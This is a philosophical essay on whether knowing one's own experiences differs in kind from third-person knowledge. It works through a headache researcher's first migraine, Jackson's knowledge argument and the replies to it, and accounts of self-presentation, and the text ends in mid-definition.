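# Does first-person knowledge of experience differ in kind? The case of researchers who fall ill with the disease they study

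## What a researcher learns by falling ill with the disease they study

First-person knowledge of experience is what people know of their own pains, moods and sensations through having them. Most philosophers since Descartes have thought it markedly different from knowledge of the outside world, including other people's minds, but they have not agreed on what the difference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised by Brie Gertler and Matt Duncan in November 2026), a minority deny that it is special.

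In rare cases, a researcher develops a disease after spending years studying it. Newsweek's *What Happens When Scientists Fall Sick With the Very Disease They Study?* profiles three people to whom this happened. If they learned something by falling ill, one can ask what it was and whether further research could have taught them the same thing.

Faraidoon Haghdoost is a doctor from Iranian Kurdistan and a research fellow in headache disorders at The George Institute, according to the institute's page *Dr Faraidoon Haghdoost*. He had studied headache for several years before he had a migraine. In *When the Doctor Becomes the Patient*, on the website of the patient organisation Migraine & Headache Australia, he describes what he knew beforehand and what happened to him.

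He knew that some migraine attacks begin with an aura, a temporary disturbance of vision or another function. He knew that a likely cause of aura is cortical spreading depression, a wave that moves across the surface of the brain as nerve cells lose their normal electrical charge, and that the pain depends on trigeminovascular pathways, the nerves that serve blood vessels around the brain. He had discussed with colleagues the newer drugs that act against CGRP (calcitonin gene-related peptide), a signalling molecule involved in attacks. He had also listened to patients describe their symptoms.

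The attack began while he was watching a film at home. He could not read the subtitles clearly and wondered whether his attention had slipped. Then he looked at the wall and saw a crescent-shaped distortion that lasted about 30 minutes. He began to suspect a migraine. A pulsing headache followed, first on the right side and then over the whole head. It was moderate at most and did not worsen when he moved, but he could not bear the light of the television or any sound. The headache lasted 24 to 30 hours. The day before, he had told friends that he felt a profound gloom although everything seemed fine. On the day of the headache, the gloom deepened. He went to the office, felt as if he were moving through darkness, and left early to sleep.

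He wrote afterwards that none of his reading or conversations with patients "could have prepared me for the reality". He picked out the unpredictability of attacks, the sensory overload, and the fatigue and low mood, which he now saw as disabling in ways that go beyond the physical symptoms. He also said that he understood his patients' fear, frustration and helplessness "on a visceral level". He can hardly have been unaware of any of this before he fell ill, since a headache specialist knows that migraine is unpredictable and brings fatigue.

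### Some terms

Haghdoost's headache was a phenomenal state, a mental state that feels like something to be in. Pain and nausea are phenomenal states, but high blood pressure, which most people cannot feel, is not. Haghdoost had first-person access to his headache, meaning he was aware of it by having it. Everyone else had to rely on third-person evidence, which is available to any suitably placed observer and includes scans, tissue samples, and a person's behaviour and reports.

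Philosophers of medicine distinguish disease from illness. Carel (2024), in *What a mess*, uses "disease" for the biological dysfunction and "illness" for the experience of it. She argues that the distinction matters in practice because doctors prescribe for pain, nausea and dizziness, which can be terrible to experience even when they matter little physiologically. The philosopher Toombs drew a stronger conclusion in a 1992 passage that appears in *Body objectified?*, an article on remote consultations. She held that the gap between patient and physician is "not simply a matter of different levels of knowledge" but reflects a decisive difference between living an illness and giving a scientific account of it.

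Toombs may be right, but the distinction between disease and illness does not establish her claim. Both are things to know about, and a person can study either from outside. Carel herself describes the study of illness as a research programme that compares experiences and puts them into words. A headache specialist who collects patients' descriptions of their auras is studying illness with third-person evidence. Haghdoost had been learning about both disease and illness for years.

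### Five gains, and which of them a colleague could have supplied

His account mixes together several things he gained, some more mysterious than others: how an attack feels, the knowledge that he is himself a patient, which textbook category his symptoms fit, how much the condition disables people, and a changed feeling toward those who have it.

Of the things Haghdoost learned, the textbook category depended least on feeling the attack himself. He matched his crescent to number 13 in a published set of 26 aura pictures, and he classed the gloom as a premonitory symptom, one that precedes the attack proper. A colleague who had heard his description could have done the same. The diagnostic criteria are public, in the third edition of the International Classification of Headache Disorders (ICHD-3). Under its *1.2 Migraine with aura* (2018), a patient must have had at least two attacks. Each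 must include a fully reversible aura symptom and show at least three of six features, such as a duration of 5 to 60 minutes for each symptom, or a headache that accompanies the aura or follows it within an hour. A first attack therefore always misses at least one criterion and can be classed at most under *1.5.2 Probable migraine with aura*, which covers attacks that meet all but one of the requirements. A second attack would settle the diagnosis, and a colleague could make it as well as Haghdoost could.

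The gloom is an even clearer case. He felt it for a day without knowing what it was. First-person access gave him the feeling, but he needed the headache and what he had read about the phases of an attack to recognize it as part of a migraine.

A colleague could also have told him how much migraine disables people. In effect colleagues had, since he cites the finding that it is the leading cause of disability in people under 50. The Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide effort to measure ill health, provides more detailed figures. It uses surveys of the general public to give each condition a weight between 0 (no loss of health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death). *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990–2023* gives a migraine attack a weight of 0.441, with an uncertainty range of 0.294 to 0.588. It gives tension-type headache, the common dull kind, a weight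 of 0.037, about a twelfth as much.

These weights have a weakness that bears directly on Haghdoost's complaint, because they come from the public's responses to brief, plain descriptions. The one for migraine mentions severe throbbing pain, nausea, difficulty with daily activities, and sensitivity to movement, light and noise. According to the critique in *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study*, the people who wrote the descriptions had a tight word limit and were told to avoid subjective terms, so it is very questionable whether the result captures the impairment. The migraine description leaves out dread and the sense of moving through darkness. Still, this is a gap in one questionnaire, and a longer description could fill at least some of it. Haghdoost's own attack was also a poor guide to the burden of migraine. His pain was moderate, not severe as in the standard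 description, moving about did not make it worse, and he mentions no nausea. Someone who judged migraine by that attack alone would probably underrate it, so on this point I would trust the surveys, despite their faults, over the sufferer.

On this point the surveys, for all their faults, are better evidence than the sufferer.

A colleague could also have told the researcher that he was a patient, though not before he fell ill, when it was still false. People learn from a doctor every day that they have a disease they cannot feel. This kind of knowledge is peculiar because they have to recognise that it is about themselves. A doctor could read a set of anonymous case notes and believe every word without realising that the notes were her own.

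These three gains are all propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is the case, so a colleague could pass them on in sentences.

The feel of the attack is harder to learn from others, but a colleague could still have told him a good deal about it. The review *Clinical features of visual migraine aura* lists crescent and C-shaped forms among the elementary visual symptoms, with a reported frequency of 7 per cent. In the *16th European Headache Congress 2022 meeting abstracts*, Viana, Hougaard, Grøntveit Winnberg and colleagues report presenting 25 such disturbances in words and pictures to patients at four European headache centres, who were asked to pick out their own. So the shape, the usual duration, the order of events and the sensitivity to light were all on record. These descriptions still seem to leave out what it is like to have the crescent in one's own field of vision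 and to find a television screen unbearable. Frank Jackson's story of Mary raises the question of whether what is left out is a further fact. As *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it, Mary learns all about colour vision in a black-and-white room before she ever sees a colour.

The changed feeling toward patients may not be knowledge. Haghdoost already believed that his patients suffered, and he says that he already prided himself on his empathy and that the attack deepened it "in a way that only personal experience can". Yet a person can come to care more about something without learning anything new about it, as people do when they reread a familiar charity appeal after a bereavement. A colleague's words might not have moved him as the attack did, but that alone does not show that the words left out information.

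### What a difference in kind would be

The claim that first-person knowledge differs in kind is appealing because of how an attack of the disease feels, but it means little until one specifies how the knowledge differs. It might differ in what it is about, how it is acquired, how secure it is, or what form it takes.

The object of knowledge is what the knowledge is about. Knowing that seventeen is prime and knowing that it rained last night have different objects, a number and an event. If first-person knowledge differed in its object, there would be facts about experience that no amount of third-person evidence would include.

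The source of a person's knowledge is how they came to have it. One woman knows that it rained because she stood in it, and her neighbour knows because the pavement is wet in the morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the wet pavement as an example of indirect awareness. Some philosophers contrast this with acquaintance, a direct awareness without inference or description, and they think that people are aware of their own pains in this way. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, because each of us is always present to observe our own behaviour. His explanation fits moods better than it fits the crescent, which Haghdoost noticed without observing his own behaviour.

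Knowledge is secure to the extent that it is protected against error. Two passengers may both know that the train leaves at 9.14, one from the departure board and the other from memory of last month's timetable, but the first passenger's knowledge is more secure. Such differences are usually ones of degree. Showing a difference in kind would require a much stronger claim, for instance that people cannot be wrong about their own mental states. Few if any philosophers now claim this about all mental states. The more common view is that self-knowledge is more secure than perception of the outside world.

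Knowledge can also differ in form. Propositional knowledge is one form, and know-how, the ability to do something, is arguably another. A physicist may be able to explain why a bicycle stays upright without being able to ride one, and a child may be able to ride without being able to explain it. Bertrand Russell thought acquaintance was also a form of knowledge, one that needs neither concepts nor beliefs, and several philosophers have recently revived the idea.

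When philosophers speak of "privileged access" to one's own mind, they generally mean that a person's knowledge of it is more secure than other people's and comes from a method only that person can use. It is easy to confuse how someone knows something with what they know, but a method only one person can use may reveal a fact that others can know too. A woman sitting with her eyes shut can tell that her legs are crossed through a bodily sense that informs her only about her own limbs, and anyone in the room can see that they are crossed.

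Some of what Haghdoost learned is like this. He knew that the distortion lasted about 30 minutes because he had it, and his readers know the same fact because he told them. So even if he learned something in a way that no colleague could, it does not follow that he learned something no colleague could know. That conclusion requires the further premise that with phenomenal states, unlike crossed legs, having the state is the only way to grasp the fact. Some support for this premise comes from the view, held by many philosophers, that how a sensation seems is how it is, so a person who has missed how a pain seems has missed the pain itself. But this is a contestable claim about sensations in particular, and the surprise of a researcher who falls ill does not prove it.

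### Limits of the case

Haghdoost's case is weaker evidence than Mary's would be, because neither he nor anyone else has ever known everything about migraine. In ICHD-3, spreading depression is still only the "likely" mechanism of aura. He reports that the attack taught him something, but it may have filled an ordinary gap in his knowledge, such as a description he had not read or had read without much attention. If so, his report leaves open what a complete science of migraine could convey.

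Haghdoost had probably had other kinds of headache before, too. He doesn't mention any, but in *Prevalence and burden of headache disorders in Lithuania*, 497 of the 573 people surveyed (86.7 per cent) had had a headache at some time in their lives. Someone who has known a throbbing head, a glaring light and a black mood can combine them in imagination and get part of the way to a migraine. But familiarity can also mislead. *Global, regional, and national burden of migraine and tension-type headache, 1990–2016* attributes the slow recognition of how badly some headaches disable people partly to the fact that most people have headaches from time to time. Haghdoost may have been caught off guard partly because he thought he knew what a headache was.

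Finally, he tells the story afterwards. The philosopher Spener, whose 2024 book is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes deliberate attention to an experience, passive awareness of it, and later recollection of it, and argues that each has its own strengths and weaknesses. It is well documented that patients recalling an aura commonly get its side or duration wrong, or remember a gradual onset as sudden, so ICHD-3 recommends that they time and record their symptoms as they occur. A headache specialist is less likely to make such mistakes, though "24 to 30 hours" looks like an estimate. His claim that he had never truly understood migraine is harder to check than any of his timings, because it compares his present understanding with his memory of an earlier one, and nobody tested his understanding or his empathy before the attack.

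## Whether the researcher gains a new fact, a new concept or a new ability

Frank Jackson's knowledge argument uses the case of Mary, a colour scientist in a black-and-white room, to try to refute physicalism, the view that all facts, including facts about experience, are physical or depend entirely on physical facts. If the argument works, a person who has an experience for the first time can learn a fact that research could not have supplied. Most rival accounts of what such a person gains began as replies to this argument.

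Other philosophers made similar arguments before Jackson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, C. D. Broad imagined in 1925 an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel would know how the atoms of ammonia fit together and what ammonia does to the lining of the nose, but Broad thought it could not predict the smell. In 1974 Thomas Nagel argued that someone who knew every objective fact about a bat's sonar would still not know what it is like to perceive with it. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, not that it is false.

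Jackson (1982) argued in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* that Nagel's bat example left physicalism unharmed. People may be unable to imagine a bat's experience simply because bats are too unlike them, and physicalists make no claims about how much people can imagine. Jackson wanted a case in which someone plainly lacked a piece of knowledge, however good their imagination.

### Fred and Mary

Jackson's first character, Fred, sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes into two groups. Someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and removes the blindfold, and he sorts them into the same two groups again. Fred explains that he sees two colours where everyone else sees one, and that they differ as much as yellow and blue. Scientists examine him until they know everything physical about his eyes and brain, but they still do not know what the extra colour is like. If surgeons then found a way to give other people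 an optical system like his, people would say that they were finally going to find out. Jackson reasoned that they therefore could not have known everything about Fred already. The scientists are in much the same position with Fred as healthy headache researchers are with their patients.

Mary makes the same point with ordinary colours. Her physical knowledge covers all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and also what causes each state of the brain and what that state goes on to cause. The fuller version in Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, comes to this:

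1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows everything physical about other people.
2. Before she leaves the room, she is ignorant of something about other people, which she discovers on seeing colours for herself.
3. Therefore some truths about other people are missing from the physical account.

Jackson's argument concerns what Mary didn't know about other people's experiences. She learns something about her own experience of red when she leaves the room, but she had no such experience before then, so there was no fact about it for her to miss. Other people's experiences, however, had a feature all along that was obvious to those people and unknown to her, which is a problem for physicalism. Jackson also rejected two easy explanations of her ignorance. The first is that she lacked imagination, but if physicalism were true she would already know what red is like and would not need to imagine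 it. The second is that she had not worked out the consequences of what she knew, like a student who knows the axioms but has not yet derived the theorem. If that were so, we would expect her to realise on seeing something red that she could have worked out what it was like, and we don't.

Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner found in 2022 that 82 per cent of the people they surveyed thought Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red.

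Paul Churchland objected that the argument would work equally well against dualism. Suppose Mary also watches lectures, on the same black-and-white television, by a dualist who believes that experiences have non-physical properties and describes them to her. She would still seem to learn something on seeing a tomato, so perhaps the limitation lies in lectures rather than in physics. Jackson replied that nobody needs colour television to learn physics, whereas a lecture could not plausibly convey everything about how an experience feels. This answers Churchland, but Jackson must then assume that a person can learn every physical fact from words, diagrams and equations. Torin Alter has argued that nobody has established this. If the language of science cannot express some physical facts, Mary could have missed one of those. But if there are such facts, it becomes hard to say what makes a fact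 physical.

### A migraine scientist who knows everything

Jackson thought the same style of argument would work for bodily sensations, so it should work for migraine. Imagine a headache specialist who has never had a headache or an aura. She knows which cells fall silent as the wave of spreading depression crosses the visual cortex, what every fibre in the trigeminovascular pathways is doing, how each drug acts, and everything that patients have ever said or done during an attack. Then she has one herself. If she learns something about what her patients have been going through, she did not know everything about them before. She already knew every physical fact, so she has learned a fact that is not physical.

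Haghdoost said that he now understood his patients better, which is the kind of claim this argument requires. But his knowledge of migraine was incomplete, so the first premise is false of him and the conclusion does not follow.

Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, prefers to consider such people in their own right. He borrows from L. A. Paul an "ordinary Mary", who knows a normal amount about brains and colour perception. She is a better guide than Jackson's Mary to what people usually gain from a new experience, and Haghdoost is a very well-informed ordinary Mary. An ordinary Mary does not threaten physicalism unless a philosopher can argue that more study would not have helped her, perhaps because a doctor who has read a thousand papers is as surprised by a first attack as one who has read ten. Nobody seems to have checked this, and even if it were true, the philosopher would still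 be guessing about a doctor who had read everything.

Haghdoost's case illustrates another distinction, which Martine Nida-Rümelin drew with a character called Marianna. Marianna leaves the black-and-white room for a place with coloured chairs and abstract paintings, but no bananas and no view of the sky. She now knows, in a sense, what blue looks like, but not that the sky looks that way to other people. She may even guess that it looks red to them. She finds out only when she goes outdoors. Haghdoost was in her earlier position while he felt the gloom but had not yet connected it with migraine. His later conclusion about his patients was riskier than hers about other people, because migraine varies a good deal from person to person.

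### Whether complete knowledge would leave anything to learn

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. He thinks people who agree with Jackson have imagined someone who knows an enormous amount rather than someone who knows everything. In his version of the story, her captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. Mary is not fooled, because she already knows exactly how each colour would affect her nervous system and can tell from her reactions that the banana is the wrong colour.

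Many philosophers doubt that Mary could do this. Even if she could, it would not settle the matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. She may see the banana, notice her reactions and infer that this must be what people call blue. She would then have formed a new idea of blue on the spot and attached her old knowledge to it, giving her beliefs she did not have in the room. Similarly, Haghdoost recognised his aura from published pictures, but this does not show that he already knew what an aura was like. Dennett's argument succeeds only if Mary knows how blue looks before she sees it.

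This is hard to believe, partly because people can learn physics whatever senses they have. A scientist blind from birth could have the same complete theory as Mary, and she would then also have to be able to work out how blue looks. The contrast Jackson draws with other sciences in *Mind and Illusion* makes it harder still. Anyone who knows enough about the molecules of a substance and the forces between them can work out whether it is a liquid, but nobody has any idea how to work out the look of red in the same way.

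Dennett's supporters can reply that this is what one would expect from people who do not have the complete theory. Stoljar similarly argues that people are in no position to say what Mary could deduce, because they may not know the relevant physical facts. Tom McClelland turned this point into a dilemma. If Jackson's supporters have no reason to think that a finished science would leave out how experiences feel, they should not trust their verdict on Mary, and if they do have one, they already have a case against physicalism and do not need her. This is a good reason to doubt that the knowledge argument proves its conclusion, but not a reason to believe that Mary would know what red is like, and still less that a real researcher could learn what an experience is like by reading.

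### Abilities

David Lewis agreed with Jackson that lessons would not be enough. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he grants that no course in physiology will teach someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, what it tastes like. But he denied that tasting it supplies information. For Lewis, a person gains information when they can rule out a possibility that was open before, and the taster rules out nothing. Instead, she gains the abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict, by imagining it, whether she would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience. Laurence Nemirow had already proposed that to understand the experience of seeing red is to be able to visualise red at will.

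Lewis compared Mary to a machine with two parts. One part stores information, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it encounters and checks later patterns against it. The machine could store a full description of a pattern without having a template for it, since the first part need not be able to build templates for the second. When the machine encounters the pattern, it gains a template but no information. The New Atlantis recounts Lewis's other example, a person who can recognise a C-38 locomotive by sight but could not write down its geometry. Another person might know the geometry by heart but fail to recognise the engine.

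Much of what Haghdoost describes fits the view that he gained new abilities. When his first aura began, he wondered whether his attention had slipped. Next time he will probably recognise an aura within minutes, and he can predict that he will want the television off. A colleague could have told him every fact about the crescent without giving him these skills.

Earl Conee objected that the abilities are not necessary for knowing what an experience is like. He imagined a Mary who has no visual imagination. When she stares at a ripe tomato, it seems clear that she knows, at that moment, what it is like to see red, although she will not be able to picture it later. Nemirow replied that Conee may have removed this knowledge along with the imagination, because people who say that someone knows what red is like assume that the person can imagine it. Cath thinks this reply is inadequate. People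 do assume this, since the knowledge and the ability normally occur together, but Conee's point is that someone could have the knowledge without the ability. A patient who will be unable to recall the pain of an attack afterwards surely knows what it is like while it lasts.

Conee also argued that the abilities are not sufficient for knowing what an experience is like. In his example, Martha has seen burgundy red and fire red but never cherry red, which lies between them. She is very good at visualising intermediate shades, so she is able to imagine cherry red. Conee says she does not know what cherry red is like until she imagines it. This example is less convincing, because one could just as well say that Martha knows and has not yet thought about it.

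Cath suggests that a person may know an experience while having it simply by having and noticing it, and know it afterwards through the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise it. This would save part of Lewis's view. Lewis would not have accepted the division, since he could say that a person without those abilities does not yet know the experience. Still, it suits illness, where a patient does seem to know an attack in one way while it is happening and in another way a month later.

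Jackson himself raised a different objection. Suppose Mary had once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she now knows what other people experience, but then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. In the end she decides that she does know. Her abilities stay the same while she deliberates, so Jackson concluded that her worry was about whether she had learned a fact, though he admitted that he had no proof. A follower of Lewis could answer that she is asking whether other people are in the same state that she can now imagine, and that she knew enough neurophysiology to settle this before she left the room.

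Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing-that. On their view, Mary knows how to imagine red if she knows, of some way of imagining red, that it is a way for her to do so, and thinks of that way in practical terms. The ability view would then be about propositional knowledge. Even so, Lewis's reply to Jackson might survive. In earlier work, Cath proposed that Mary could have known the same proposition in theoretical terms while in the room, and merely comes to know it in a new, practical way. Stoljar (2015), in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, also thinks that Lewis can answer the objection. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that almost everyone who writes about Lewis takes him to exclude all knowledge-that, when he excluded only "information" in his own special sense.

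### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson eventually accepted physicalism and the ability view, though not for Lewis's reasons. In 1982 he had held that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, have no physical effects. This caused a difficulty about Mary, because seeing red leaves a memory trace in her that sustains her knowledge of red from then on. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argued that her change from ignorance to knowledge has purely physical causes, so she should not form opinions about it that go beyond what those causes require, such as the belief that she has discovered something non-physical. He also took back the claim that a person must have seen red to know what it is like, because a false memory trace would give them the same knowledge.

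Jackson still had to explain why so many people, including his younger self, were sure that Mary learns a new fact. In *Mind and Illusion*, he explains their certainty by arguing that experiences represent how things are. When someone sees a tomato, the experience represents the tomato as red, and people mistake that redness for a property of the experience itself. A person who believes in fairies represents the world as containing something non-physical, and physicalists can accept this without believing in fairies. Colour vision also delivers complicated information so quickly that people take it to be about something simple and intrinsic, which they can't find in physics. When Mary leaves the room, she enters a new kind of representational state. Jackson now thinks that knowing what that state is like means being able to recognise, remember and imagine it.

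A migraine aura suits this account well. When Haghdoost looked at the wall, he saw a crescent that was not there. His experience misrepresented the wall, so there is no need to suppose that his mind contained a crescent-shaped object. The account fits the headache less well. Jackson concedes that doubts about his starting point tend to concern bodily sensations, where how much a person dislikes a pain is arguably part of how it feels. It is harder still to say what the gloom represented.

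### Knowing an answer and knowing a feeling

Lewis's view and Jackson's later view both require that Mary, when she learns what red is like, does not learn the answer to a question she had before. That is difficult to reconcile with how people talk. Stoljar points out that the phrase "what it is like" has two uses, and Cath builds on his distinction. If John wonders what it is like to have a toothache, he wants an answer to a question. If he hates what it is like to have a toothache, he hates a feeling. "John knows what it is like to have a toothache" can mean either that he knows an answer to the question or that he knows the feeling itself, as one might know a person or a city.

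On the question reading, "knows what it is like" works like "knows where" and "knows why". Someone who knows where Bill is knows, of some place, that Bill is there. Cath therefore accepts what he calls the answer condition, that knowing what an experience is like requires knowing an answer to the question of what it is like. An answer is true or false, so on this reading knowing what an experience is like is at least partly propositional knowledge.

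The two readings seem to give Lewis a defence. He could say that the abilities he describes explain how a person knows the feeling, and that Mary already had the answers while she was in the room. Conee, who thinks that Mary gains acquaintance with red but learns no new fact, could say much the same. Cath replies that Mary might naturally exclaim that she had always wondered what it is like to see red, and now she knows. People can only wonder about questions, so if Mary is right that she now knows, she has gained an answer as well as a feeling.

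Conee replied that Mary, while still in the room, could have watched someone look at a tomato and thought that red things look *that* way, meaning the way they looked to him. Her thought would have been true and she would have known it. But, as Cath argues, following Michael Tye, this does not seem to be the same state of knowledge she is in when she attends to her own experience and thinks that it is like *this*. Haghdoost could similarly have watched a patient in the middle of an attack and thought that migraine feels the way it was feeling to her. His thought would have been true, but it would not have prepared him any better for his own migraine.

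Cath's argument is a strong objection to the claim that Mary gains only abilities. It gives less support to Jackson's original argument. It shows that people treat Mary as having found an answer, but that answer might concern a fact she already knew in some other way.

### An old fact and a new concept

Many physicalists say that Mary gains a phenomenal concept, which picks out an experience by how it feels and which people usually form by having the experience. The concept lets her think new thoughts, but a physical fact she already knew makes those thoughts true. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus and there is only one fact. In the same way, the migraine specialist knew that her patients' brains went into a certain state, and after her own attack she knows that they felt like *this*. On this view, she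 has gained a second way to think about the same brain state.

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers (2004) thinks that the reply fails but agrees that Mary forms such a concept. He distinguishes the redness of the apple, a property of an external object, from phenomenal redness, a property of her experience. Her new concept is of phenomenal redness. Physicalists and their critics therefore agree that she gains a concept but disagree about whether she also learns a new fact by gaining it.

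The comparison with Venus raises a problem for physicalists. A person can be unaware that the morning star is the evening star because the two names are tied to different properties, being visible in the morning and being visible in the evening. If Mary's two concepts of red experience work like that, one is tied to a physical property and the other to how the experience feels. The feeling then looks like an extra property, and she has learned a new fact about it. Brian Loar answered that phenomenal concepts work differently from names for Venus. To have one is to be able to recognise a kind of experience when it occurs. The experience triggers the concept directly, and Mary doesn't pick it out by any further property. Critics such as Joseph Levine reply that this leaves out the way the feeling is present to her mind. Smoke also triggers an alarm, but it isn't present to the alarm in that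 way.

Derek Ball and Tye doubt that there are phenomenal concepts, if these are concepts that only someone who has had the experience can possess. People correctly use many words they only half understand, because they rely on others who understand them better. Mary could talk and wonder about red experiences while she was in the room, so on this view she already had the concept. Alter answers that she had it only at second hand and gains mastery of it outside the room. This seems right, but it means that she gains a better understanding of a concept and not a wholly new one.

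Physicalists say that people's phenomenal concepts have some special feature, and that this explains why Mary could not work out what red is like. In his most general objection, often called the master argument, Chalmers asks whether one can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to this one in which people's concepts lack that feature.

- If one can, then nobody can deduce the special feature from physics, and physicalists have replaced one mystery with another.
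- If one cannot, then anything physically identical to a person has the feature, including a zombie, an imaginary physical duplicate with no experience at all. But a zombie does not know what red is like. So the feature is not enough to explain what Mary learned.

Katalin Balog has defended the physicalists against this objection. She argues that they can accept that people can conceive of the concepts as missing, and give the same explanation as before. If a phenomenal concept has an experience as one of its ingredients, a description in physical terms will always seem to leave the experience out, even if it leaves out nothing. This defence assumes physicalism, as Chalmers's supporters will say, but the assumption is allowed because the physicalist's aim was only to show that the knowledge argument does not refute the view.

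The later Jackson, now a physicalist, also rejects the reply. He thinks that a true physicalism must let us deduce everything, in principle, from the physical facts. In *Mind and Illusion* he compares experience with the temperature of a gas. Someone who knew everything about how the molecules moved and what their motion caused could deduce that the gas was hot. If she could not, she would have no grounds for believing that it had a temperature as well as moving molecules. He thinks that physicalists who say experience depends on the brain in a way nobody could deduce likewise have no grounds for believing that there is experience as well as brain activity. Loar's supporters call the comparison unfair because, on their account, the concept of temperature allows deductions that phenomenal concepts do not.

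For a researcher with incomplete knowledge, the concept view assumes less than Jackson's original argument and explains more than Lewis's. It fits Haghdoost's own description, that he learned his patients' attacks felt like *this*, and it does not require any fact about the attacks that science could not discover.

### Two scientists

Knut Nordby was a vision scientist and a complete achromat, a person who sees only in shades of grey. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, he recounts how as a child he sorted his blocks in daylight into piles of red with black and green with blue, and coloured the sky light green, yellow or pink. At school the teacher put up cards with the vowels in red and the consonants in black. Nordby could not see what she meant until one morning in late autumn, when the electric lights were on and the vowels suddenly looked dark grey. After that he often used different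 kinds of light to tell colours apart.

People who wanted to watch Nordby fail asked him to name the colours of scarves and ties. In self-defence he memorised the colours of his own clothes and learned some rules, such as that glass that looked very dark to him was usually cobalt blue and glass that looked a bit lighter was usually bottle green. He fooled some people this way. A friend of the family thought his parents had never taught him the names of the colours and tried to do so herself, without success. Nordby writes that although he had studied the physics of colour and the physiology of the receptors thoroughly, none of it helped him understand what colours are really like.

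Nordby is the nearest real counterpart to Mary in her room. He used colour words to say true things, as Ball and Tye would expect, and could even recognise some colours by the shade of grey he saw. But these uses were second-hand, and by his own account something was missing. He could not say what, because he never saw colours and so could not compare. His testimony does not refute Dennett, because nobody in his lifetime knew everything about colour vision. His inability to work out what red looks like does not show that a person with a complete science of colour vision could not.

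The neurobiologist Susan Barry gained a new kind of visual experience in her late forties. She had been cross-eyed since infancy and had no stereo vision, the sense of depth that comes from combining the slightly different views of the two eyes, until she trained her eyes with an optometrist. She described the change in *Fixing My Gaze* (2009). One of the first things she noticed was that the steering wheel of her car seemed to float in front of the dashboard. Later, walking in a snowfall, she felt that she was among the flakes, which had previously seemed to fall in a sheet in front of her.

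Barry is a better witness than Haghdoost in one respect, because she had said beforehand what she expected. Years earlier the neurologist Oliver Sacks had asked her whether she could imagine what it would be like to see with two eyes. She said she thought she could, since she taught neurobiology and had read the research on binocular vision. After her vision changed, she wrote to tell him that she had been wrong. She was therefore withdrawing a confident claim that her scientific knowledge was enough, as well as remembering that she had been ignorant.

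It is harder to say what she learned. She had always known that the steering wheel was in front of the dashboard, and she could judge distances by other means, such as which object hid another. She learned how the gap between the two looks to people with stereo vision, rather than a new fact about the car. Lewis would say that she became able to recognise and imagine that look. On Cath's account she also got an answer to Sacks's question. Whether she would already have had that answer if she had known all of neuroscience remains as open as it was for Mary. Her knowledge was extensive but incomplete, and she had seen a great deal of the depth that is visible with one eye, which may be why she thought she could imagine stereo depth.

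### What each reply implies for the difference in kind

According to Jackson's original argument, first-person knowledge differs from third-person knowledge in what is known, because some facts about experience are missing from all third-person evidence. He said explicitly that his argument concerns what Mary knows, whatever kind of knowledge it is. If Dennett is right, first-person knowledge differs only in its source, and this difference is harmless because Mary could have reached the same knowledge by calculation.

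Lewis and Nemirow treat first-person knowledge of experience as a different form of knowledge, an ability, but not as knowledge of a new object. They also don't require it to come from a special source. Lewis allows that artificially produced traces of the taste of Vegemite would do as well as eating it. Conee also treats first-person knowledge as a different form of knowledge, acquaintance, and argues for this from what it is to be aware of a feeling while it is happening.

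For Loar, the object is the same and the form is propositional in both cases, but the concepts differ, which one could count as a finer difference of form. If only people who have had an experience can master the concept of it, the source differs as well, although implanted memories might get around this requirement too. None of these accounts implies that the knowledge is more secure, since Mary could still misremember the shade of the tomato an hour after leaving the room.

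## How an experience presents itself to the person who has it

A person can learn about a bruise by looking at it or by pressing it, and nobody concludes that sight and touch give two kinds of knowledge. A headache also presents itself differently to the patient and the doctor. Many philosophers think this difference goes deeper, because the pain seems to be present to the patient without anything else revealing it. To show that the patient's knowledge differs in kind from the doctor's, they have to explain what this unusual presence is and why it should produce a separate kind of knowledge.

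### From inner perception to self-presenting states

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano held that every mental act is directed at itself as well as at its object. Someone who hears a note is mainly aware of the note, but is also aware, in passing, of hearing it. Brentano called this inner perception. He thought inner observation, in which a person turns their full attention on a mental state to study it, was impossible. A man who tries to watch his own rage finds that it has already cooled. In *Introspective Acquaintance*, Anna Giustina calls this the phenomenal modification problem and complains that most current theorists neglect it. The neglect matters because nearly all of them rely on attention to explain how people know their feelings. If attending to a headache changes it, the patient learns about the changed headache and perhaps not about the one she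 had a moment earlier.

Brentano's student Alexius Meinong used the term self-presentation for the way an experience presents itself to the person who has it. A person can think about a joy she is feeling now without a separate idea to present it, because the joy is there and can present itself. To think about a tree, she needs an idea that presents the tree but is not itself a tree.

Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher who took the term from Meinong, turned it into a definition about evidence. In the second edition of his *Theory of Knowledge* (1977), a proposition is self-presenting to a person at a time if and only if

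- it is true at that time, and
- necessarily, if it is true at that time, then it is evident to the person at that time.

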